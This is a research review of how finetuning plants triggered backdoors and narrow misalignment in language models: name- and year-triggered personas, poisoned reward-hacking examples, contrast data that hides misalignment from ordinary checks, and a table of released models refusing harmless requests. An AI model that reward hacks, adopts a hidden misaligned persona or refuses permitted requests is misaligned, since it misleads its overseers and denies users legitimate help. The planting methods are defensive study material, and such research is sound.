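The bird experiment reuses Audubon's outdated bird names. Finetuning on these names, with no trigger or clean data, had given GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona, but Betley and colleagues found no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. In the new training data, when a user named Michael asks for a bird, the answer is an outdated name such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". When Alice or James asks, the answer is a name from the same book that is still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". Finetuning on this mixture gave Qwen3-8B a persona that it hardly showed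 otherwise, and the persona's average rate for users with other names stayed at or below 6.1%.

The 71.9% is probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. They hand-checked 220 answers from the Gemma model that the judge had counted as 19th-century. The main rater, also somewhat lenient, found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments without a consistent character. On a subsample of 40 answers, this rater accepted 47.5% and a stricter one accepted 27.5%. If those proportions held for Qwen3-8B, the true rate with clean data would be between 20% and 40%. The fragments appeared only in answers to Michael, so the effect still depends on the name, but "persona" is too strong a word for many of these answers.

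The third setting concerns harmful behaviour, and its poisoned examples showed reward hacking, which is satisfying a grading rule without doing the task properly. For example, when the assistant was asked to define a term and told that the score depended on the density of technical keywords, it wrote a string of keywords. The poisoned examples had an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The clean examples were answers the model gave to similar tasks before it was finetuned, with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

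The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so the 6.7% from poisoned examples alone is barely higher. With 20% poisoned examples, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the assistant prompt. It was 9.5% under a vaguer prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention grading. Some of the answers were much worse than anything in the training data, such as telling an aunt or uncle that a swallowed button battery was safe. Every run in this experiment had the same number of training steps, so training length does not explain the differences. The rates are small, though, and Clarke and colleagues measured them at each run's worst epoch (pass through the data), which raises them a little. Students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% on the same measure.

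The last setting does not involve a language model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then finetuned it on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, none of which had the patch. They then tested whether adding the patch to these other digits would make the network label them as 7. With 500 patched, mislabelled digits in the training set, it did so 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, compared with at most 0.3% when there was no patch. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

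This small network also connects homeopathic learning with the Hitler dataset. On digits from 0 to 4, the kind in the poisoned data, the network trained without clean digits almost always answered 7 when the patch was present, and 83.5% of the time when it was absent. The clean digits therefore confined an existing behaviour to the patch for these digits, but created a new behaviour for 5, 6, 8 and 9.

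### What the effect depends on

The clean examples need to resemble the poisoned ones. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. In the bird experiment, the best clean data used modern names for the same species as the poisoned examples. At 4% poisoned data, this gave a persona rate of 60.1% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.8% for other names from Audubon's book and 41.0% for a separate list of modern bird names. General instructions had no effect.

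The need for matching clean data was less strict with reward hacking. The share of misaligned answers was 15.7% when the clean data was matching tasks, 9.7% when it was general instructions, 6.0% when it was maths word problems, and 6.7% with no clean data.

When the poison is already strong, contrast data can be much less specific. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, and 1,500 examples without a trigger made it give misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of ordinary questions. They then marked 6,000 such examples with a meaningless tag and added 30,000 general instructions without the tag. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 38.7% to 43.5% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, compared with 4.8% for the original model. General instructions and maths problems were also enough as contrast data in the Hitler dataset. Clarke and colleagues found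 no homeopathic learning in the financial data, since the poison worked without dilution.

The trigger is also necessary, because without a distinguishing feature the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. When the experimenters removed the names from both the poisoned and the clean lists, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90% with names.

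The model also needs a minimum amount of poisoned data to learn the backdoor. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists, but reached 18.0% with 500 and 70.0% with 1,500. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples processed before each update. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 64 or fewer produced no German, even though the model took more training steps. The threshold was close to one poisoned example per batch.

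The optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into changes in the weights, made a large difference. All the main language-model experiments used AdamW, which, unlike plain stochastic gradient descent, adapts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the student never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent passed on some of the persona but did not tie it to the name. The rate was 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for prompts without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues caution that these runs may have had too little training. The size of the adapter mattered much less, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. Updating all the weights also worked at first, but in six of nine runs the German answers later disappeared.

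### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. The regression has two inputs. One represents the task, such as a request to continue a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger, the name Michael. The output is the amount of the trait in the answer, which is θ for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The question is how much of θ the fit assigns to the task (b_task) and how much to the trigger (b_trig). Leaving out random noise, the fit chooses them to minimize

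```
n_p (θ − b_task − b_trig)²  +  q n_c b_task²  +  a b_task²  +  c b_trig²
```

The symbols are:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger.
- n_c is the number of clean examples, which contain only the task.
- q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. It is 1 for the same prompts without the trigger and 0 for unrelated data.
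- a is the penalty for assigning the trait to the task. It has the same effect as a extra examples with the task and no trait.
- c is the penalty for assigning the trait to the trigger. It has the same effect as c extra examples with the trigger and no trait.

Clarke and colleagues assume that a network represents the whole task, including the kind of request and the answer format, much more strongly than it represents one name. A small change in the weight on the task can therefore have the same effect as a large change in the weight on the name, and the penalty favours small changes.

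At the minimum, the pull of the poisoned examples balances the cost of each coefficient. If r is the part of θ that the fit leaves unexplained, then n_p r = (a + q n_c) b_task = c b_trig. The trait thus divides between task and trigger in inverse proportion to the two costs, a + q n_c and c. Since r, b_task and b_trig add up to θ, the share L = b_trig/θ that goes to the trigger is

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))
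```

An ordinary chat prompt may include the name Michael but does not ask for a list of numbers. A trait tied to the number task therefore does not appear in chat, and L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt includes the name.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03, and about 96% of the trait goes to the task. Adding more poisoned examples barely raises L, because c/a stays at 30 however large n_p becomes. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and L = 1/1.315, or about 0.76. The clean examples penalize tying the trait to the task, so most of it goes to the trigger instead. The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the model, because L is not a percentage of answers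 and its constants are only illustrative.

The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning (1972), which Clarke and colleagues cite, follows the same logic. When two cues always come before the same outcome, an animal that strongly associates one of them with it learns little about the other. Presenting the stronger cue without the outcome weakens that association, and the other cue can then gain strength.

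The formula accounts for many of the ablation results. Unrelated clean data has q = 0, so it changes nothing, and without a trigger there is no b_trig. The formula also caps L at 1/(1 + c/n_p), so with 500 poisoned examples and these constants, L cannot exceed 0.25 however much clean data is used.

### Where the regression fails

For a fixed total, the formula's peak is at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), provided that a is small. With q = 1 and 30,000 examples, this is almost exactly half. The German experiments peaked at 30% and 35%. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which is hard to justify when the clean examples are number lists in the same format. However, the predicted curve is very flat there, with L = 0.81 at 30% poisoned and 0.83 at 50%, so differences between sets of runs could easily move the peak that far.

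The formula is less accurate when a high share of the lists is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues trained students for a single pass over a million different lists. German answers to Michael were most common when about 2% to 50% of the lists were poisoned, and rare at 95% and above. With the illustrative constants, the formula gives an L of 0.97 at 95%. Training was close to unstable at such high shares, which may explain some of the difference between the formula and the results.

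The regression also cannot explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without clean data. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time, still without any German for other names. Nor does the regression explain why more data of both kinds can hurt. When the teacher was a model trained to be misaligned only towards Michael, its number lists made the student misaligned 70% of the time with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, but only 26% of the time with 150,000 of each, the reverse of what the formula predicts. Because the formula does not include batches, it also misses the threshold of about one poisoned example per batch and the decline when more clean data pushes the average below that. It does not account for the dependence on the optimizer either. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a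 simplified hypothesis, and their tests used small open-weight models and mostly a single trigger name.

The regression is missing an input for the Hitler dataset. It assumes that chat prompts never contain the task, so it predicts that a trait not tied to the trigger will not appear in chat. But GPT-4.1 trained on the 90 answers alone showed the persona in ordinary conversation, so the trait must have become attached to something that the training examples share with every conversation. The obvious candidate is the Assistant's own character. This fits the proposal by Zhao and colleagues that a shared default persona influences a model's behaviour in all contexts.

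## Triggers that the training data never shows

The triggers in the previous experiments, such as the name Michael or the START and END markers, appeared in the finetuning data. In the Terminator experiment, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the data.

### The Terminator experiment

In the first Terminator film, a robot travels back to 1984 to kill John Connor's mother before he is born. In the second, set mainly in 1995, a reprogrammed robot of the same type travels back to protect John as a boy. Betley and colleagues finetuned a model only on examples of protective goals like those in the second film, yet it adopted the killer's goals when the prompt gave the year as 1984.

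To answer this way, the model has to use the finetuning examples to infer which character from pretraining would give those answers. It also has to infer what that character wants in 1984 from pretraining alone, because the finetuning data contains nothing about it.

Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Their account suggests a way to write the two inferences as one formula, a weighted sum over possible characters c:

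```
p(answer | year) = sum over c of  w(c) × p(answer | c, year)
```

Here w(c) is the weight that the finetuned model gives to character c, and the other factor is the probability that this character would give the answer in that year. Finetuning mainly changes the weights, while the model learned the probabilities in pretraining.

Suppose that only two characters fit the training data: a robot bodyguard who protects people in every year, and the Terminator of the film series, whose goals depend on the film. The training examples cannot distinguish between them because both would give the same answers in every training year. In 1984 only the Terminator would give murderous answers, so the share of such answers to the 1984 prompt is roughly the weight the model gives to that character. Answers that mention details from the films would favour the Terminator over the bodyguard. A neural network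 need not calculate such weights, but the example shows why the test needs a year that was missing from training.

The films' killer and protector are also two different machines. A model that had learned to play only the second film's robot would have no basis for acting as a killer in 1984. The model must have grouped the two robots together, as writing about the films often does by calling both "the Terminator".

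It is less clear how often this happens. Later papers mostly reuse other parts of Betley and colleagues' work, such as the bird names and the Hitler dataset. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as an example of inducing a backdoor by changing the current year, but gives no success rate. Betley and colleagues reportedly also ran an experiment in which number codes stand for US presidents, but only this outline of it is available.

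### Inferring a fact from scattered examples

Inferring a character from its goals is an example of a more general ability, which Treutlein and colleagues (2024) call inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*. A model infers a fact from many training examples, none of which contains it, and then uses the fact without those examples in its context.

In the best-known task from Treutlein and colleagues, the model must infer the identity of a city. The training data gives the distance and direction between known cities and a place with a meaningless name, such as "City 50337", which is 16,900 km from Sydney. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known one, and a few circles together leave only one possible location, Paris, though no single example shows this. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model could not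 infer the answer from a nearby city.

They finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 such examples about five hidden cities. When asked directly which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When the models had to choose a food commonly eaten in the city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. This resembles the two inferences in the Terminator case, because the models identify the city from the examples and know from pretraining what people eat there.

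The other four tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact. Models trained on individual coin flips learned something about each coin's bias. The experimenters could tell models trained on a coin with a bias of 0.8 from models trained on one with a bias of 0.7 by comparing the probability each model gave to a bias of 0.8. This worked in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. Models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write the function's definition, though they had trouble with more complicated functions.

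In the task most like the Terminator experiment, the hidden fact had no name. For each example, the experimenters picked one of two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and gave three inputs with their outputs, without labeling the function. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked which functions they had seen, they did poorly, though better than chance. The Terminator data doesn't label the character to be inferred either, but the Terminator is well known, whereas the pair of functions was arbitrary.

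In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. They still thought models were unlikely to show this ability in situations relevant to safety, because those would require much more complex inferences. The Terminator experiment, a year and a half later, suggests that a harmful inference can be quite simple if the model already has most of the information.

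Later work has applied the idea to a model's own character. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a model's ability to describe its own trained behaviour as another case of inductive out-of-context reasoning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models finetuned on trivia gave answers such as "World Domination" and "Self-Preservation" when asked what goal they would pursue if no one controlled them.

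### Training on descriptions

In an intermediate case, the training data describes a conditional behaviour but never demonstrates it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example showed it doing so.

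Hua and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The finetuned model added them both when told that it was being evaluated and when it could infer this from the prompt.

These experiments show that a model can turn a stated fact about a character into behaviour. They are weaker evidence for inductive backdoors, because the documents state the link between cue and behaviour, so anyone who read them would know what to test. In the Terminator case, the corresponding statements are descriptions of a film in the pretraining text, and nobody wrote them about the model.

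### Why a year can act as a trigger

Pretraining text connects many facts with dates, and models learn these connections. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models prefer a fact with a correct date to the same fact with an incorrect one. The five best of the 18 models preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, and even models with fewer than 500 million parameters did better than chance. The experimenters suggest that models connect a fact most closely with the years when it starts or stops being true, because the training text mentions those years with it more often. By the same reasoning, 1984 should be a strong cue for the killer robot, since the first film came out and is set in that year.

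Models may also recognize a time period from a description in words. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that respond both to a year written as a number and to a description of it. Disabling these heads made models worse at recalling facts that depend on time, but not at answering other questions. Many different wordings might therefore activate a backdoor tied to a period.

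Prompts also often include dates for innocent reasons. Llama 3's system prompt, for example, gives the current date. A model may therefore receive the trigger without anyone intending it, though a real prompt is unlikely to give 1984 as the current year.

To see what a stated year changes in a model, Van Adrichem and colleagues measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If the next word is "was", the model is treating 1960 as past. They inferred the model's current year from the point where it switches from the past tense to the present or future. For 13 base models, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

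In the next test, the system prompt of a small model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, said "The current year is" followed by a year between 1900 and 2250. A version finetuned with a year in its system prompt named the stated year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version finetuned without one. But both versions used verb tenses that matched the stated year in fewer than 2% of cases. When told that it was 1988, the version finetuned with a year gave 1988 as the current year but still used the past tense for years up to about 2022. Larger models had the same problem to different degrees. The best, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, always named the stated year, but its tenses matched in only 53.3% of cases.

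If the Terminator model is similar, a prompt that sets the year to 1984 changes the year the model gives and the character it plays, but not everything it has learned about time. This would be enough for a backdoor, and it would make a convincing 1984 persona poor evidence that the model as a whole "believes" it is 1984.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that in OLMo 2 7B, a year determines the verb tense through a single direction in the activations at the year's last token. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the verb changed to match that year. In early layers, this worked more than 90% of the time even with four-digit numbers that were not dates. A model with the Terminator backdoor might therefore react to 1984 as a house number, though this experiment tested verb tenses, not personas.

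Future dates are different because a model has learned no events associated with them. It can still recognize that a date is later than anything in its training data, and the switch in verb tense shows that models make this distinction fairly precisely. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) considers triggers of this kind. A model can infer from such a trigger that it is probably in use rather than in training, as the sleeper agents could from the change of year, but the trigger cannot bring in a character's history as 1984 does.

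### Trained dates and inferred dates

When the trigger date appears in the finetuning data, it can be arbitrary, like the one Zhao and colleagues tied to risky financial advice, because the model only has to associate it with the answers. An inferred date must already mean something to the model, which limits an attacker's choice. But because an inferred date is absent from the finetuning data, searching that data for suspicious dates won't find it.

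A model's response to a date other than its trained trigger is leakage, which contrast data can reduce. An inferred trigger is a date that never appears in training, so a response to it is the intended effect. Examples from other years cannot prevent this response and may encourage it by teaching the model that the character's goals depend on the year.

Some evidence suggests that the difference extends to the model's internals. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare ordinary backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The same five features were among those that changed most in different backdoors. Turning down one of them reduced the success of the year-triggered backdoor by 98%, and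 turning down another reduced the success of a backdoor for unsafe advice in particular countries by 81%.

The shared features did not reliably control a model with an inductive backdoor. This may be because an inferred trigger works through what the model has learned about a character, not through a mechanism common to planted triggers. But the problem is not specific to inferred triggers, since the features also had weaker effects on a backdoor that the experimenters planted by editing the weights directly. The best feature reduced that backdoor's success by only 42%.

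### Generalization or recall

The Terminator result is recall in the sense that the killer's goals come from pretraining text. The open questions are whether finetuning on the protector's goals caused the model to produce the killer's goals when the year is 1984, and whether the model did so by identifying the character. The absence of 1984 from the finetuning data does not settle this, because four other explanations are possible. Each calls for a different control.

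The original model might already answer as a killer robot when told that it is 1984 and asked about its goals. Running the same prompts on the model before finetuning would test this. Dubiński and colleagues ran this kind of control in a different experiment. The harmless system prompts that brought out misalignment in their finetuned GPT-4.1 did not do so in the original model or in a version finetuned on secure code.

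Alternatively, any unfamiliar year might make the model hostile, perhaps because finetuning taught it protective goals only for particular years. The control is to try other years missing from the data, such as 1975 or 1985, in which the film character has no mission to kill. Murderous answers only for 1984 would be good evidence that the model uses the film's date. As a related baseline, Treutlein and colleagues scored answers about one code name against the correct answer for another, to check that a model was not giving the same plausible answer to everything.

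1984 is also the title of George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state, so a model that has learned to play a robot might turn menacing in that year for a reason unrelated to the Terminator. To rule this out, an experimenter could finetune a model on a different friendly robot, with the same years and format, and then set the year to 1984. If that model stayed friendly, the Orwell explanation would fail. A similar test with another character whose dark period falls in a less notorious year would be stronger.

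Finally, the model might memorize its finetuning examples and infer the answer from them only when it receives the test prompt, rather than during training. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, with no finetuning and no written reasoning. It essentially failed on three of the five tasks, including the one about cities. They concluded that models probably infer the hidden fact during finetuning, since GPT-3.5 often could not infer it even with the examples in its prompt. This argument is weaker for newer models, because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at learning from examples in the prompt in preliminary tests, and today's models are far more capable than either.

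No later paper that discusses Betley and colleagues' work reports how the Terminator model did on these controls. The cleanest test would use an invented film series instead of a famous one. Experimenters could first train a model on documents that describe the films, including one in which the hero is a killer, and then finetune it on the hero's goals in every year except that film's. They would know exactly what the training data contained about the missing year, and could vary the amount. Treutlein and colleagues did something similar with functions. Because a model may have seen simple functions such as x + 14 many times in pretraining, they also tried ones with large random constants, such as x + 883, and the models still did well.

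## Which cues switch the persona on, and when it spreads

Researchers can easily name a trigger they planted, but they don't choose the full range of prompts that bring out the behaviour after training. In several experiments, researchers finetuned a model on a mixture of good and bad examples without choosing a trigger, then looked for the prompts that brought out the bad behaviour.

### Poisonous fish and insecure code

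In one training mixture from Dubiński and colleagues, every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on versions in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for fish. They then asked the models the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, both in the usual form and in a version that mentioned fishing or the sea.

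With 20% fish recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the user asked it to pick historical figures for a seafood dinner party. These rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. Still, the training data consisted of recipes, so the cue had widened from fish dishes to the sea in general.

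An ordinary safety check would have missed this. The finetuned GPT-4o also matched the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models that are misaligned in all settings do worse on it. The behaviour was less confined to the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the usual questions even with 10% fish recipes, and more with 30%.

The other mixture combined the insecure code dataset with everyday chat requests that GPT-4.1 had answered. Here the test cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

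| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, Python-string prompt | GPT-4.1, Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without that system prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, so including 10% ordinary chat was enough to hide nearly all of the effect. With the prompt, the share of insecure code made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4o.

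Results on some single questions differed from the averages. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, adding more insecure code to the training data sometimes lowered the rate of misaligned answers. To check whether this was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares of insecure code, and the confidence intervals at the high and low points did not overlap. The regression model of how a trait divides between task and trigger does not predict this, because in that model unrelated clean data has no effect.

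### How far the cue reaches

Other code-related cues also raised GPT-4o's misalignment. A web-application template and a fill-in-the-blank template raised it the most. A note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less, which suggests that the format of the training data mattered more than its subject.

However, a single sentence can be enough to switch the persona on. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about computer security, law or medicine, and mixed in 20% ordinary requests with good answers. They put one sentence in front of the standard questions. For the security model, the user might mention being busy changing the company's passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck. As a control, the user mentioned something unrelated, such as reorganizing recipe cards.

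| Subject of the bad advice | No added sentence | Sentence about everyday life | Sentence about the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Law | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Medicine | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

Most of the effect is broad misalignment, though the added sentence may turn a general question into a request for advice on the training subject. If a user mentions stomach pain and then complains of boredom, for example, a model that replies with bad medical advice is only doing what it was trained to do. Mai and Kaczér therefore used a judge model to select the prompts that could not be read as asking for such advice. On those prompts, the rates were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

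Their explanation is that a prompt has two parts, the situation the user describes and the request. For example, both parts might concern security in the bad examples and neither in the ordinary ones. The model can then lower its loss by tying bad answers to security requests, which is the narrow lesson, or to any mention of security. The data don't favour the narrow lesson, because no example combines a security situation with an unrelated request and a good answer.

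This account fits the advice experiments well, but the repetition of the fish experiment less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fish mixture produced 5.4% misaligned answers with no cue, 17.8% with a marine cue and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking. Four fifths of the training recipes were safe, so cooking mostly came with good answers, and under this account the cooking cue should have had a weaker effect than the marine cue. The model seems to have learned to associate recipes with poison without fully learning that only fish recipes contained it. The insecure-code mixture had no effect on this model, with or without a cue, but undiluted insecure code barely affected it either.

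Unwanted behaviour tied to an invented token can still spread to prompts with related meanings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a token named after the word "quarantine" as the marker for such behaviour. Without the token, telling the model that it was an assistant in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode raised misalignment in all three cases compared with a plain assistant prompt. These prompts had made no difference before the model was finetuned on risky advice. Prompts that negated the instruction often triggered the behaviour too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

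An innocent reason for a request can also become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the control data from the original work, in which the user gives an innocent reason for wanting insecure code. They then asked the standard questions inside a similar note about class materials and legitimate purposes. The rate of misaligned answers was 7.1% with the note and near zero without it, while a model finetuned on secure code stayed near zero either way. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The innocent reason in the training data therefore prevented general misalignment, but one of the two models still gave some misaligned answers when the questions included a similar reason.

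### Measuring narrowness

The experiments so far ask whether a given cue works. Zhao and colleagues ask how much of a behaviour stays with the prompt under which the model learned it, and call the answer narrowness. Write B(s; t) for how often a model finetuned under system prompt t shows the behaviour when it runs under system prompt s. Then

```
narrowness(t) = B(t; t) − average of B(s; t) over the other prompts s
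```

The average excludes prompts that ask for the behaviour. A value near zero usually means the behaviour appears everywhere, though it could also mean the model never learned it. The backdoors for risky financial advice score 39.3 percentage points with the alchemist's creature as the trigger, 20.5 with the date 2031-07-04, 11.4 with the code string and 8.2 with the session number.

The creature is the only one of these four prompts that gives the model a different character to play, which fits Zhao and colleagues' Persona Hierarchy Model. In this theory, every prompt brings out a local persona, and the default persona influences all of them. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, finetuning changes the part that all the personas share, so the behaviour spreads. If it brings out a distant persona, finetuning mostly changes that persona.

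To test this, they needed a measure of distance that did not depend on the finetuning. They ran the original model on 10,000 passages of web text with a given system prompt in front and averaged its activations at the last token of the input. They did the same without a system prompt, to represent the default persona. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, taken over a band of middle layers:

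```
distance(t) = 1 − cos( average activation with t, average activation with no system prompt )
```

They then finetuned 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with the user's arithmetic, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as an angel, a secretary and an amnesiac, and a string of gibberish.

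Prompts further from the default persona gave narrower behaviour. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. The correlation was stronger for some behaviours than for others, and Zhao and colleagues use distance to rank prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, whereas the cue in the Hitler dataset is an instruction about answer format within the user's message. Such an instruction hardly suggests a different speaker, so the theory would predict that a persona trained behind it spreads unless clean examples prevent this, which is what happened.

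### Where the behaviour sits in the model

A correlation could have many causes, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened inside the models, using a method called patching. A chat prompt starts with the system prompt, followed by the user's message and then a few tokens that open the assistant's answer and are the same in every conversation. They ran a finetuned model, replaced its activations at one layer and one of these positions with those of the original model, and checked how much of the behaviour disappeared.

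Patching the system prompt removed more of the behaviour than patching the opening tokens in models where the behaviour had stayed narrow, and the reverse was true in models where it had spread. For example, in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the opening tokens at a single middle layer cut the cheating from 72% to 46%. This makes the idea of a shared persona more concrete, because a behaviour that depends on tokens present in every conversation can appear in every conversation.

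Earlier finetuning also affects how far a persona spreads. Zhao and colleagues finetuned models in two stages, the first without a system prompt and the second under another prompt. When both stages taught the goblin habit, narrowness after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 for models that skipped the first. Part of this difference is expected, since the first stage alone had already put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage raised that figure to 68.0%, although it used only one prompt. In models that skipped the first stage, the same training put goblins into only 0.4% of answers under other prompts.

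The effect also carried over between unrelated behaviours. Goblin training in the first stage lowered the narrowness of agreeing with wrong arithmetic from 20.7 to 7.4. This training also moved the later prompts closer to the default persona.

In a more direct test, they first trained the model to respond to web text under a persona prompt just as it would with no system prompt, and only then taught it the behaviour under that persona prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations they tried. For cheating, it fell from 18.5 to −0.1 under a "playful mentor" prompt and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a "competitor" prompt. For the goblin habit under the playful mentor prompt, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, even though the distance to the default persona shrank to about a sixteenth. Something besides distance must keep the goblin habit confined to the persona prompt, perhaps how naturally the habit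 suits the character.

### Spread without a persona

A finetuned behavior can spread beyond its original setting without being a persona. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) finetuned four small models on advice that was sound in its context. One dataset recommended choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, and another recommended keeping and sharing research data. They then asked similarly worded questions about people at work or app users' private data, where such advice is wrong.

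After finetuning, the share of answers with advice that discriminated by gender rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A third dataset, with factual descriptions of dangerous acts such as animals leaping from cliffs, made models more careless about human safety, although the Llama models were already careless and got only slightly worse. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no finetuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time.

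Rewording the questions to share as few words as possible with the training data lowered the rates, but not to their original levels. Bakman and colleagues attribute the spread to the models' activations, which are already similar for questions from the two settings before finetuning. Training that shifts one set of activations therefore shifts the other in the same direction.

Finetuning on fish recipes taught GPT-4o to poison food, and it then gave bad answers on many subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea. Finetuning on breeding advice had a narrower effect, because the model applied the same advice to people and nothing else changed. A developer who filtered the breeding data for harmful examples would have kept nearly all of it.

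### Misplaced behaviours in released models

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and researchers had finetuned them to study such effects. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for similar conditions in models that companies had already released. Post-training data comes in chunks, each assembled to teach one thing, such as coding or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in a chunk share an irrelevant feature, the model may learn to show the behaviour that chunk teaches whenever a prompt has that feature.

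An automated search found the examples. It combined up to five short descriptions of prompts (such as "uses formal vocabulary") and had a model write a prompt that fit them. A judge then scored how badly the tested model showed a given behaviour in the wrong setting, and descriptions that produced high scores were used more often in the next round. After several rounds, the search returned 75 prompts and answers for each model and behaviour. The table gives the share of these that showed the behaviour in the wrong setting.

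| Model | Refuses a harmless request | Wrongly contradicts the user | Sticks to the task and ignores distress | Writes code nobody needs | Uses maths nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
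| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

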